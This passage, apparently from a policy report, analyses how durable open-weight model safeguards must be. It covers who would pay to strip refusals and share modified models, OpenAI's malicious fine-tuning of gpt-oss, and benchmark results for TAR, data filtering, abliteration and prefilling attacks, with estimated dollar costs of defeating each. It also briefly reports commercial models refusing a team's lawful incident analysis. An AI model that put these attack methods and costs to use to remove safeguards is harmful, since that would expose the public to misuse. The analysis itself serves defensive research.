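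A simple calculation shows how much this might matter to a safeguard. Suppose k people would each get a benefit worth v from a modified model, and removing the safeguard costs D, which is less than v. Each decides once, without knowing what the others will do. A person who pays ends up with v − D for certain. A person who waits gets v only if at least one of the others pays. If each person holds back with probability q, waiting is worth v × (1 − q^(k−1)). People are undecided between the two, and so behave unpredictably, when the two amounts are equal:

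q^(k−1) = D/v

The chance that none of the k people pays is q^k, which equals q × D/v. In a large group q is close to 1, so this chance is only slightly below D/v.

If 100 people each value the modified model at $100,000 and durability is $50,000, the chance that nobody pays is about 50%. With only two such people it is 25%, so the larger group is less likely to produce the modified model. With 100 people and a durability of $50, the chance that nobody pays falls to about one in 2,000.

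Durability can therefore help a little even when it is far below the largest sharer's budget, so the drop in the earlier calculation of users is somewhat less sudden. But the benefit is probably smaller than a 50% chance suggests, because people can decide more than once. Someone who has waited three months for a modified model can give up waiting and pay for the tampering themselves, so durability is more likely to delay the model than prevent it. Many producers also gain something from being the one who publishes, such as a reputation, followers or paid work, which offsets some of the cost of tampering.

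### What must be true of the richest attacker

The best-resourced attacker sets the bar only if three things are true of that attacker.

The attacker must want this particular model modified, and a state or a very large company may have no use for it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay against restricting open models, says some groups can train their own models from scratch or get existing ones through blackmail, bribery or theft. A government that already has a capable model without refusals has little reason to pay to remove them from another. It might still want a published model because it is cheap to adapt, or because using it leaves no trail back to the government's own laboratories.

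Other people can use the modified model only if the attacker also publishes it, sells it or fails to protect it. Governments and criminal groups that depend on an advantage over others have an obvious reason not to publish. A state might still release a harmful model to cause trouble for a rival, but a plan that assumes this would need some evidence that states do this with models.

Finally, the attacker's changes must be useful to later users. A military agency might spend $10 million teaching a model about one manufacturer's control systems, but a fraudster who got the file would gain nothing from that training. This condition is easy to meet when the attacker removes trained refusals and much harder when the attacker has to add missing knowledge. The usual ways of removing refusals remove most of them at once, so a novelist who wants violent scenes and publishes the modified model also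 removes refusals that would have hindered a poisoner. If the developer has instead kept knowledge of poisons out of the model, the novelist has no reason to add it, and only people who want that knowledge would pay to do so.

The highest sharer budget, B*, is therefore the largest budget among the people who meet all three conditions, and it can differ for each kind of harm. In the invented population of 10,000, suppose 50 people want help with poisons and none can spend more than $10,000. If the safeguard is trained refusal, B* for poisons can be as high as the richest person's $5 million, whatever that person wanted the model for. If the safeguard is missing knowledge, B* for poisons is at most $10,000. A safeguard of the same durability therefore protects far better in the second case. This limit isn't fully reliable, because a lawful chemist might publish a model trained on closely related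 material, but surely far fewer people would do that than dislike refusals.

Willingness to publish can matter as much as money. The table uses the same 10,000 people as before: 9,000 can spend up to $100, 900 up to $10,000, 99 up to $100,000, and one up to $5 million.

| Who would share a modified copy | Highest sharer budget (B*) | People with access if durability is $50,000 | People with access if durability is $1 million |
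|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $5 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Everyone but the richest person | $100,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Only the 9,900 who have $10,000 or less | $10,000 | 100 | 1 |

If the richest person keeps the copy private, a developer who planned for $5 million has aimed 50 times too high.

The developer usually won't know who would publish, so the size of each group matters. Suppose each person is 5% likely to publish, independently of the others. The chance that the richest person publishes is 5%, while the chance that at least one of the 99 people with $100,000 does is 1 − 0.95^99, or 99.4%. So B* is almost certainly at least $100,000 and probably not $5 million. If publishing is rare but not extremely rare, the budget to worry about is the largest one that many people have. The richest attacker probably won't publish, but a developer might still want to guard against that attacker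 if the model could help someone kill thousands of people.

### Sales and leaks

Two things can push B* above what any willing sharer would spend for their own use. One is money from other people. If the 10,000 people would pay for a modified copy whatever they would have spent on tampering, their combined willingness to pay is $24.8 million:

(9,000 × $100) + (900 × $10,000) + (99 × $100,000) + $5 million = $24.8 million

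That is the most a seller could raise by charging each person the maximum they would pay. A seller who has to charge everyone the same price could raise $1 million by selling to all 10,000 people at $100 each, or $10 million by selling to the 1,000 richest at $10,000 each. The $10 million is twice what the richest person in the group could spend alone. A durability of $6 million would stop all 10,000 people if each acted alone or relied on a sharer's own money, but a seller charging $10,000 could still make a profit, and 1,000 people would have the modified model.

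In practice, sellers would struggle to collect this much. The first customer can copy the file and give it away, after which nobody else has a reason to pay. The film studios have the same problem. Raising the money in advance avoids it, but contributors have to trust a stranger to deliver. People who want a model for lawful fiction can organise a collection in public, but doing so would be dangerous for people planning a crime.

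A seller who keeps the weights and charges for access avoids both problems. Customers never get the file, so they can't pass it on, and the seller can recover a large outlay over months. This makes hosting the most plausible way to finance an expensive attack on a durable model. It is also the easiest to interrupt, because the service needs payments and machines that others can cut off, and customers lose access when it closes.

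The other upward pressure comes from people who never meant to share. Everyone with access to a private copy is a possible source of a leak. If a number of people, n, have access and each leaks with probability p, the chance of at least one leak is:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in 1,000, the chance is 95% with 3,000 people and 2% with 20. A copy is therefore much safer with a small team inside a company or agency than with a large group of outside researchers. But the risk continues for as long as the copy exists, and a 2% chance every year adds up to about 18% over ten years. The formula also doesn't account for thieves who may target the most valuable copies.

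A rich attacker who wants to keep a modified model secret still matters somewhat, because the copy could leak. The developer can treat such an attacker as someone with a small probability of sharing the model after a delay. By the time it leaks, better models may have made it less important.

### Who has paid so far

Most known sharers are hobbyists who have spent very little. 10a Labs found one who has been publishing modified models since January 2024, nearly two years before Heretic automated the removal of refusals from models. This person fine-tunes models on data with the refusals removed. Heretic seems to have made hobbyists more likely to continue, since 48.7% of its users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods.

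Many of these people appear to want entertainment. 10a Labs found 92 small GitHub projects for erotic role-play or storytelling, which it describes as mostly personal projects or the work of niche communities. They average 3.7 stars each, so they aren't popular with other programmers, and probably not with the public either.

Others want to get work done. In July 2026 a team investigating an attack on its own systems found that commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and didn't need a modified copy. But a security firm that met the same refusals in an open-weight model would have a lawful reason to remove them.

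The clearest case of a company paying for tampering is Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It commissioned the developer of the Dolphin models to modify a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI. The developer combined fine-tuning with a direct edit of the weights. Venice reports that the modified model refuses 2.2% of requests on a censorship test, though this is the company's own figure for a product it sells. Venice also published the weights, so others could repackage the model without paying.

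Venice may not have lost many customers by publishing the model, because it sells the convenience of not having to run it. Suppose the commission cost $50,000, an invented figure. At its price of $0.20 per million word fragments of input, Venice would take in that much by selling 250 billion fragments, or $5 worth to each of 10,000 customers. Running costs would be extra, but a modest-sized business could afford a commission that few hobbyists would pay for. Venice also hosts a model that someone modified with Heretic, so it evidently relies on the free tool for some products.

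The motives of whoever shares a modified model don't limit what later users do with it. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use either Venice's service or the model it commissioned, including coding assistants and ordinary chatbots. At least one was a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot made for criminals. Venice is a commercial company that wanted a less restrictive product, but a criminal could get the same model without dealing with a criminal supplier.

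Some people who share modified models do have harmful aims. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People in that trade modify and share models because they want the abusive images. This evidence comes from image models and may not carry over to weapons, where someone planning an attack gains little by equipping strangers.

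Past spending can give only a lower bound on B*, because nobody pays more than a job costs. If a safeguard costs $20 to remove, a sharer with $200 and one with $2 million both spend $20. Even the expert work on Kimi K2.5 cost only about $1,500. As long as removal is that cheap, we can't observe how much the community would spend on something harder. The commenter's $1 million figure could be ten times too high or too low and still fit the record so far.

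There is more evidence about sharing itself. Many people with lawful motives, including some businesses, openly publish modified models. Appeals to conscience are unlikely to reduce B* much when the publisher sees the change as an improvement for customers or a defence of free expression.

### The developer as the strongest attacker

A developer can avoid estimating B* by asking instead how dangerous the model would be if the strongest plausible attacker modified it. OpenAI tried this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models, says that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

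The company acted as the attacker itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, malicious fine-tuning, which goes well beyond removing refusals and aims to make the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field. The researchers trained the model in biology and hacking by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

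For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while it worked, so it could look up knowledge it lacked. For hacking, the model wrote and ran code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI simulated an attacker as capable as a leading AI laboratory, using what it calls its "field-leading training stack", meaning its own software and methods for training models. No hobbyist has these, and few companies do. In contrast, Rosati's "baby" attacks simulated an attacker with a small dataset.

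OpenAI tested whether the modified gpt-oss-120b would reach "High" capability, a level in the company's own framework for dangerous abilities. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviewed the tests, concluded that the model did not. Wallace and colleagues found that the modified model did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was also below High in both fields.

The second question was whether a release would give attackers something they couldn't already get. OpenAI ran its biology tests on other open-weight models, and on most of the tests, at least one of those models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological ability available in open models but did not substantially advance it. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, and the company kept the modified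 versions private.

This approach has a clear advantage over a test of durability. If even a leading laboratory can't make a model dangerous, the developer doesn't need to predict whether a hobbyist or a state would publish a modified copy, or how much they would spend on it. Someone will almost certainly remove the model's refusals cheaply, but that doesn't change the conclusion for the fields tested.

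The evidence also has limits. OpenAI tested its own product and its own advisory group judged the results, though outsiders can repeat the tests because the weights are public. The tests covered biological and chemical risks and hacking, so they provide no evidence about fraud, harassment or sexual abuse material, for which a much less capable model may be enough. The result also reflects the training methods of 2025, and someone with better methods or better tools to connect to the model could get more out of the same weights years later.

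If every developer asks only whether its own release is much more dangerous than existing models, open models can become dangerous in small steps that each look acceptable. If each release raises some measure of dangerous ability by 5%, for example, the measure roughly doubles after 14 releases. OpenAI's second question, used alone, would not protect against this, but the first does because High is a fixed level.

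Wallace and colleagues found that filtering dangerous material from the training data was ineffective as they applied it to gpt-oss, unlike the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and they complain that companies often don't report how much data they removed. A developer therefore can't assume that filtering has made the dangerous knowledge harder to restore until somebody has tried to restore it.

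If the modified gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI would still have had to work out whether anyone who would publish a dangerous version had the means to make one. It would also have had to guard the dangerous model it had made, because anyone who stole that file could use it no matter how well the public version resisted modification.

### The case for planning against ordinary users

Some people would plan defences only against ordinary users, not against well-funded attackers. States and large companies can get what they want in other ways, and even researchers who work on tamper resistance doubt that they can stop such attackers. Ordinary users are far more numerous, and a defence might work on them. On this view, it is pointless to demand protection that matters only against attackers who don't need the model.

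The bar can also be set too high. A rule that no open-weight model could meet would in effect forbid open release. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* warns that regulation of this kind could leave the most powerful technology with groups that have the resources to train models or are willing to steal them, and that large differences in power have historically led to violence. Even an achievable safeguard can be a burden if it also resists the harmless fine-tuning that hospitals, translators and small companies depend on. People who can't adapt a protected model would have a lawful reason to look for an unprotected one.

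The argument is right about states that keep their work to themselves. Making a model more durable to keep it from a government that can train its own is a waste of effort, and a developer can ignore such attackers unless there is reason to expect them to publish or leak a modified copy. But the argument is wrong about everyone else because it ignores sharing. A safeguard tested against an amateur with a home computer will keep out amateurs only until a company like Venice.ai or a determined hobbyist publishes a modified copy. The evidence so far is that this takes between hours and a few weeks for popular models.

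Planning against ordinary users makes sense for models that nobody is likely to modify and publish. An obscure model in a narrow field may attract no hobbyists, and few hobbyists may be able to run a very large one. The largest sharer's budget could then be close to an ordinary user's, and modest durability might be enough. This reasoning doesn't apply to popular general-purpose models, because they attract people who publish modified copies, and a small number of models receive most open-weight downloads.

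The concern about openness also depends on which attackers the developer counts. A rule that required models to withstand the richest attacker would ban nearly all of them. A rule based on B* requires less, and may require much less for some harms, because few people who would publish a model want to teach it to make weapons. Restricting such knowledge would leave the model open to most lawful changes, including the removal of refusals that users find annoying.

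## How durable a safeguard must be when modified models are shared

A safeguard holds back the public only if removing it costs more than B*, the most that anyone willing to share a modified copy will spend. Researchers who test safeguards seldom report this cost. They usually report how many steps of fine-tuning a model withstood, and they choose the kind of fine-tuning themselves. To compare their results with B*, one has to convert the steps into dollars and consider whether an attacker would have found a cheaper method.

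### What safeguards have withstood

In 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a training method for models that already have an ordinary safeguard. In each of 750 rounds, TAR simulates a 64-step fine-tuning attack, measures how much harmful ability the attack recovers, and adjusts the model's original weights so that the same attack would recover less. It also penalises changes in how the model handles harmless text.

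The researchers assumed an attacker who uses only fine-tuning and stops after about 500 steps. They tried up to 26 such attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying the data, the learning rate and the training method. The table gives the average percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly after these attacks. Guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No defence | Best other defence, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge without and with TAR |
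|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Dangerous chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

After attacks, the model protected with TAR still scored near chance on chemistry and hacking and far below the undefended model on biology, but TAR lowered its general-knowledge score by 7 to 13 points. TAR's resistance varied more when the attacker trained only a small set of extra weights, as most producers do when fine-tuning. TAR also did much less to preserve trained refusal. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

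Researchers who propose defences often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues looked at tests by other teams and put the limit of the best training algorithms at several hundred steps of harmful training. Other teams usually undid the leading methods within dozens of steps, and the methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

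Filtering the pre-training data has held up longer. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion word fragments each, then attacked them by fine-tuning on scientific papers about the subjects they had filtered out. The attacks ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million fragments. That was more steps than in any earlier study they compared, but only about 0.06% of the amount of pre-training data. Two of the four runs trained all the weights, and the other two trained a small add-on.

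Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of dangerous biology, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer without reading them, which left 868. They also added a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. Before any attack, the filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. In all but one comparison, they also resisted attacks better than models with safeguards added after pre-training.

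This result is limited because the questions test knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs. The researchers also stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard questions, so these were not leading models even for their size. The defence failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and gave it a passage containing the answer, as did every other safeguard the researchers tried, alone or in combination. They point out that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without the model, so this failure may matter less than it seems.

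In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals throughout pre-training, also trained the model to do badly on it. To bring the one-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Medical knowledge was a harmless stand-in, and the model was very small, so the factor of 20 may not carry over to a large model or a dangerous subject.

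### Results that depend on the attack

A safeguard can survive 10,000 steps because it is strong or because the tester picked a poor attack. TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues used to attack 21 open-weight models, guards against a poor choice of attack by trying 40 settings for each of nine attacks on each model. It kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on an ability test by no more than 10%. A separate program scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were.

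Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. The protected version of Llama 3 published with TAR did somewhat better than the undefended model, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower. But it scored only 18% on the ability test, compared with about 45% for the original, so it had lost much of its usefulness before anyone attacked it.

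Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The results for one defence, Booster, depended heavily on the attack. Against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful, a tuned version of Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 with every version of Booster they tried. TamperBench has so far covered only safeguards based on refusal, and mostly models of up to 8 billion parameters, though a few runs on models of 32 and 70 billion gave similar scores.

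Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measured the course of an attack as well as its end. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested each one every 100 steps. At each test they calculated:

resistance score = safety × capability

Safety is the share of dangerous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The two numbers are multiplied, so a model can't score well by being safe but useless, and the scores are combined over the whole run. TAR came last, with 0.145 in the published ranking (the text gives 0.161), because it got most of the harmless questions wrong as well as nearly all the dangerous ones. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, came first with 0.358.

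Each test used only 100 questions, so small differences in the ranking mean little. A Llama 3 model with one of the defences scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. The researchers want to give more credit to a model that holds for 400 steps than to one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. That is reasonable when each user carries out their own attack. But if one person carries out the attack and publishes the result, later users get the final model, and the extra 350 steps give protection only while that person is running them.

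When modified models are shared, the worst case is the better guide of TamperBench's two summary figures. The other figure, the average over all malicious attacks, gives some idea of how much searching an attacker would have to do, while the worst case gives the result of that search. Later users don't have to search, because the person who publishes the modified model has already done it for them.

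Domenic Rosati, whose 2024 forum post started the exchange about attack budgets, has since questioned the results for filtering too. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models of O'Brien and colleagues on dangerous biology questions for 293 steps. As expected, the filtered model learned more slowly, reaching 58.5% on its training questions compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. But after some of its weights were rescaled, which takes little compute and leaves a model's answers unchanged, the filtered model reached 69.3%. Rescaling could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though its training data had included all the dangerous material.

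They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own. That seems too strong a conclusion from an experiment with three runs per model and 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original. On questions that the models had not trained on, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0%, up from 45.3% but still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. Their more general point is better supported. They prove mathematically that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it in a single step, so a lack of knowledge alone doesn't guarantee that an attack will be slow.

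### Attacks that need no training

TAR, like most defences of its kind, simulates fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and another safeguard, SEAM, against attackers who do no training. SEAM prepares a model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general abilities, so an attacker who does no fine-tuning avoids that damage.

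The researchers used abliteration and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. These attacks raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. With SEAM, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 73% to 96% of requests after abliteration, compared with 85% to 97% for the ordinary model. TAR held up better, though its results are inconsistent. For one test, the paper gives a harmful-answer rate of 33% in one place and 77% in another.

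Those figures overstate the attack's success, because the researchers counted a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer. A producer who publishes one file must choose one version. With one version chosen in advance, SEAM let through 58%, 84% and 8% of requests on the three tests, and TAR let through 6%, 30% and 40%. With five versions, SEAM's figures rose to 69%, 95% and 90%. Anyone can download five files, so TAR offers some protection against this attack and SEAM offers very little.

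*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion from tests of three other small models, and recommends that developers test prompts, internal activations and weights before release. Kuo and colleagues added abliteration to the attacks used to train a defence. This cut the attacks' success by 10% to 20%, but many still worked.

Both studies concern refusal. Abliteration can't supply knowledge that a model never had, so the findings are much less damaging to filtering.

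### From steps to dollars

Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring tampering. Casper and colleagues list four measures in use: steps, tokens (word fragments), computing and effort. A step can involve one example or hundreds, and it costs more on a large model than on a small one. Dollars are a better unit for comparison with B*, although converting to them requires a few assumptions.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated what the attacks of O'Brien and colleagues cost. The four runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and an hour on one such processor costs about $5:

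2 processors × 17 hours ÷ 4 runs × $5 = $42.50 per run

Runs that train all the weights take longer than the others, so Maiwald and colleagues round up to 10 processor-hours and $50. The original description of the 17 hours is a little ambiguous, and if each run took that long, the cost would be $170.

At $50 for 10,000 steps, one step costs half a cent. The next table applies this rate to the other tests, which used models of roughly the same size. Some used fewer examples per step, so their real cost was probably lower.

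| Test | Steps | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened attack, Hossain and colleagues | 64 | $0.32 |
| Attack on filtered models, Rosati and colleagues | 293 | $1.47 |
| Usual attack on TAR; attacks by Dahlgren and Muhamed | 500 | $2.50 |
| Attack on filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | $50 |

Casper and colleagues write that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost "tens of dollars". The table gives a similar cost, $10 to $50 for 2,000 to 10,000 steps, but this is not independent evidence because Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers. The time estimate looks optimistic for the longest attacks, since ten processor-hours on two processors take five hours.

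The $50 figure may understate the computing cost of undoing the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as the amount needed to undo it, while O'Brien and colleagues say the filtered models withstood that many. On the second reading, this particular attack would need more than $50 of computing to succeed. An attacker also needs labour and data. Ten hours of skilled work at an assumed $100 an hour would add $1,000, twenty times the $50 computing cost.

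The cost of data is harder to estimate. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of papers that its owners share only with people who register. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding suitable data would slow attackers much. An attacker who had to assemble the data from scratch might spend far more on it than on everything else. But once someone publishes the dataset, people attacking later models can use it for free.

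Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict the properties of proteins, left virus proteins out of the training data, and then tried to restore what the models had missed. Data were no obstacle because they are mostly public. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, recovery cost $47 to $79 in computing. It took three to six times as much computing as for a model with 650 million parameters, so the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. The researchers think this cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

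The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for language models. Kimi K3 has about 15 times as many active weights as the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. If an attack needed the same number of steps, it would cost about $750 in computing. If suppression during pre-training also multiplied the cost by 20, as in the experiment by Glarou and Jaggi, the total would be $15,000, which would stop most hobbyists. Nobody has tested either assumption at that scale, and a cheaper attack could lower both figures.

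### Conditions for a useful threshold

An attacker spends money on more than computing, so the full formula for durability is:

D = the lowest value of (computing + labour + data) over all methods that work

A safeguard that would cost $1 million to defeat by fine-tuning therefore has a durability of a few dollars if abliteration defeats it. Blocking ten attacks may add no durability if an eleventh still works. A successful $500 attack proves that D is at most $500, but a failed one proves only that this attack doesn't work at that price. Testers can therefore lower their estimate of D with certainty, but they can raise it only when a serious search finds no cheaper attack.

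A method counts only if it produces the harm in question. If a model is trained to refuse harmful requests and also lacks knowledge of poisons, a would-be poisoner has to remove the refusals and teach the model about poisons, while someone who wants violent fiction only has to remove the refusals. Durability and B* therefore both vary by harm, and a developer has to compare them separately for each one.

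D has to exceed B* by a margin. One reason is that testers miss attacks. Another is that tampering gets cheaper, while the weights stay in circulation for years. A simple way to set the margin is:

durability needed at release = B* × allowance for missed attacks × (yearly fall in cost)^years

The yearly fall in cost is the factor by which an attack gets cheaper each year. Volkov expected this factor to be between two and ten for removing refusals in 2025. If B* is $10,000, costs halve every year, and the developer allows for a missed attack three times cheaper than the best known one, then a safeguard that should last three years needs a durability of $10,000 × 3 × 2³, or $240,000. If costs fell tenfold every year, it would need $30 million. If a regulator fixed the requirement at 10,000 steps, the computing for those steps would cost $50 today and perhaps $6 in three years.

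Making a safeguard more durable has no further benefit once D exceeds the cost of getting an equivalent model without safeguards some other way. Pre-training a replacement for one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models would cost very roughly $90,000, since pre-training used about 1,800 times as much text as the $50 attack. But the limit for those models is actually close to zero, because better models without safeguards are free to download.

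The following table applies both limits to the invented population from earlier sections, using the margin of 24 from the example (3 × 2³). It leaves out the one person with $5 million, who keeps the copy private.

| Harm and safeguard | B* | Durability needed | Cost of an unprotected equivalent | Highest durability worth having |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or sexual text, trained refusal | $100,000 | $2.4 million | Nothing, because equivalents are public | None |
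| Help with poisons, trained refusal | $100,000 | $2.4 million | $10 million | $2.4 million |
| Help with poisons, missing knowledge | $10,000 | $240,000 | $10 million | $240,000 |
| Help with poisons, missing knowledge, and a competitor's model is nearly as good | $10,000 | $240,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The first row describes most open-weight models today. The developer may have good reasons to train the model to refuse such requests, such as making it suitable for a school, but spending money to make that refusal hard to remove would be a waste. The last row is awkward for a regulator. A durability of $50,000 is enough for now, since no sharer has more than $10,000, but the margin for missed attacks and falling costs is only a factor of five instead of 24, and the developer can't widen it without the competitor's help.

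The measured costs are far below the two middle rows. Attacking the strongest tested safeguard against restoring dangerous knowledge to a language model cost about $50 in computing, or about $1,050 with the assumed labour, which is less than 0.5% of $240,000. The conclusion would hold even if the invented budgets were wrong by a factor of ten.

### Many groups and many years

The conditions so far treat B* as a known number. In practice a developer has a vague idea of who might try, how much they would spend and whether they would publish. It may be easier to think about the chance that somebody succeeds. If K independent groups each have a chance p of breaking the safeguard and publishing the result within a year, the chance that at least one does so is:

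chance of a release = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If 100 groups each have an independent 1% chance of breaking a safeguard and publishing the modified model within a year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To hold that chance to 10%, each group's chance would have to be about 0.1%.

| Groups (K) | Each group's yearly chance (p) | Chance of a release within a year | Time until a release is as likely as not |
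|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 8 months |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 1% | Almost 100% | 25 days |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 10% | 7 years |

The larger figure for K is plausible, since 10a Labs counted 1,055 producers of modified models on Hugging Face. If all of them took an interest in a new model, each one's yearly chance of success would have to be about one in 10,000 to keep the chance of a release near 10% a year. With 100 groups, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of success, the chance of a release is 10% in the first year but 39% over five years.

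The number p is the product of three shares. If 20% of groups try, 10% of those succeed, and half of the successful ones publish, p is 1%. A more durable safeguard reduces the share that succeed and probably the share that try. It doesn't change how willing the successful groups are to publish, which depends on their motives and legal risks.

The formula assumes that the groups' chances are independent, but they aren't. If all the groups depend on the same undiscovered trick, they will tend to succeed or fail together, which makes 63% too high. In the extreme case, the chance of a release is only 1% however many groups there are. But people who tamper with models publish their methods and failures, so each attempt makes the next one easier and p rises over time. For 100 groups with a 1% chance each, the true chance of a release in the first year is probably between 1% and 63%, which is too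 wide a range to be reassuring.

Some of the groups don't intend to break the safeguard. Companies constantly fine-tune open-weight models on ordinary data and publish the results. If that alone destroys a safeguard, the first such company to upload its model breaks it for everyone, and p for that group is close to 100%. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on Wikipedia text. The filtered models learned nothing dangerous. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pre-training to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working. Any safeguard must therefore at least survive harmless fine-tuning, which a developer can test cheaply.

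### What partial durability still buys

A developer whose safeguard fails these conditions can still argue that it is worth having because it delays the first modified copy, may keep some kinds of help out of that copy, and discourages people who are only curious. Publishing one modified copy ends some of these benefits for that model, though the usual reply is that it ends all of them.

A safeguard that will eventually fail can still have substantial benefits by delaying the release of a modified copy. As with copy protection on computer games, the benefit depends on the length of the delay. If 100 groups each have a 1% chance a year of releasing a modified copy, the average wait for a release is about a year. If the extra danger from a new model fades at the one-year rate assumed in the discussion of copy protection, that wait prevents about half of the harm the model could add. At 0.1%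 a year, the average wait is ten years and prevents about 91% of the harm. These benefits shrink if misuse grows in the years after release.

The evidence so far does not support delays of that length. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered language models takes about five hours of computing time on two processors, and recovering the largest protein model takes six to ten hours. Any longer delay must come from the time needed to find the data, learn the technique or notice that the model is worth modifying. Including those steps, removing refusals from popular models has taken between 90 minutes (the claimed time for Gemma 4) and a few weeks. Restoring filtered knowledge might take months, but nobody has reported a public attempt on a model that people wanted for that purpose.

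The second gain, keeping some kinds of help out of the modified copy, can last after the copy is published, because a hobbyist who removes a filtered model's refusals has no reason to restore the filtered knowledge. If a model has several independent safeguards, one publication may therefore not remove them all. Someone would have to publish a modified copy for each harm, and whoever did so for the most dangerous subjects would face more legal risk and find fewer people who want the copy.

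This gain depends on the model being unable to make up for the missing knowledge. Filtered models can use a dangerous passage they are given, and later users could connect a published copy to a search tool. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has directly tested how much worse a large model without expertise would be than one with expertise at finding and using such material. Human experts search better than novices, so some of the protection would probably remain.

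The reply is strongest against the third gain, because a safeguard discourages the merely curious only until someone shares a modified copy, which has happened quickly for popular models. The effect lasts longer for models that few people want to modify, because a curious person who finds no modified copy will usually not make one.

A partly durable safeguard can also make a model less capable. TAR lowered a model's general-knowledge score by 7 to 13 points in its developers' own tests, and two other teams found a much larger loss in the published version. A developer who accepts that loss for a safeguard that lasts a few days gives honest users a worse model for as long as they use it. Filtering looks better, since O'Brien and colleagues found no loss outside the filtered subject, and it covers the harms for which B* is probably lowest. If a developer has money for only one durable safeguard,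 the evidence favours choosing filtering and assuming that trained refusal will be gone within weeks.

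## What model hubs can and cannot remove

A developer who expects trained refusal to be gone within weeks can't rely on hubs to delete the modified copies. A hub can delete a file in seconds, and most people look for models on only a few websites. But other copies usually remain, and a hub usually acts only if its rules forbid the model.

### The rules on Hugging Face and Ollama

Hugging Face restricts content by its subject and purpose. Its rules include clauses against content designed to gain unauthorised access to devices and content that attempts to "generate malicious code", according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from ConductAtlas, an independent archive of online platforms' rules. Senator Margaret Hassan quotes two more clauses in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, one against sexual content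 made without explicit consent and the other against any sexual content involving minors. Another clause, which ConductAtlas lists as one for Australian users, requires uploaders to reduce the risk that a model will produce child abuse or pro-terror material.

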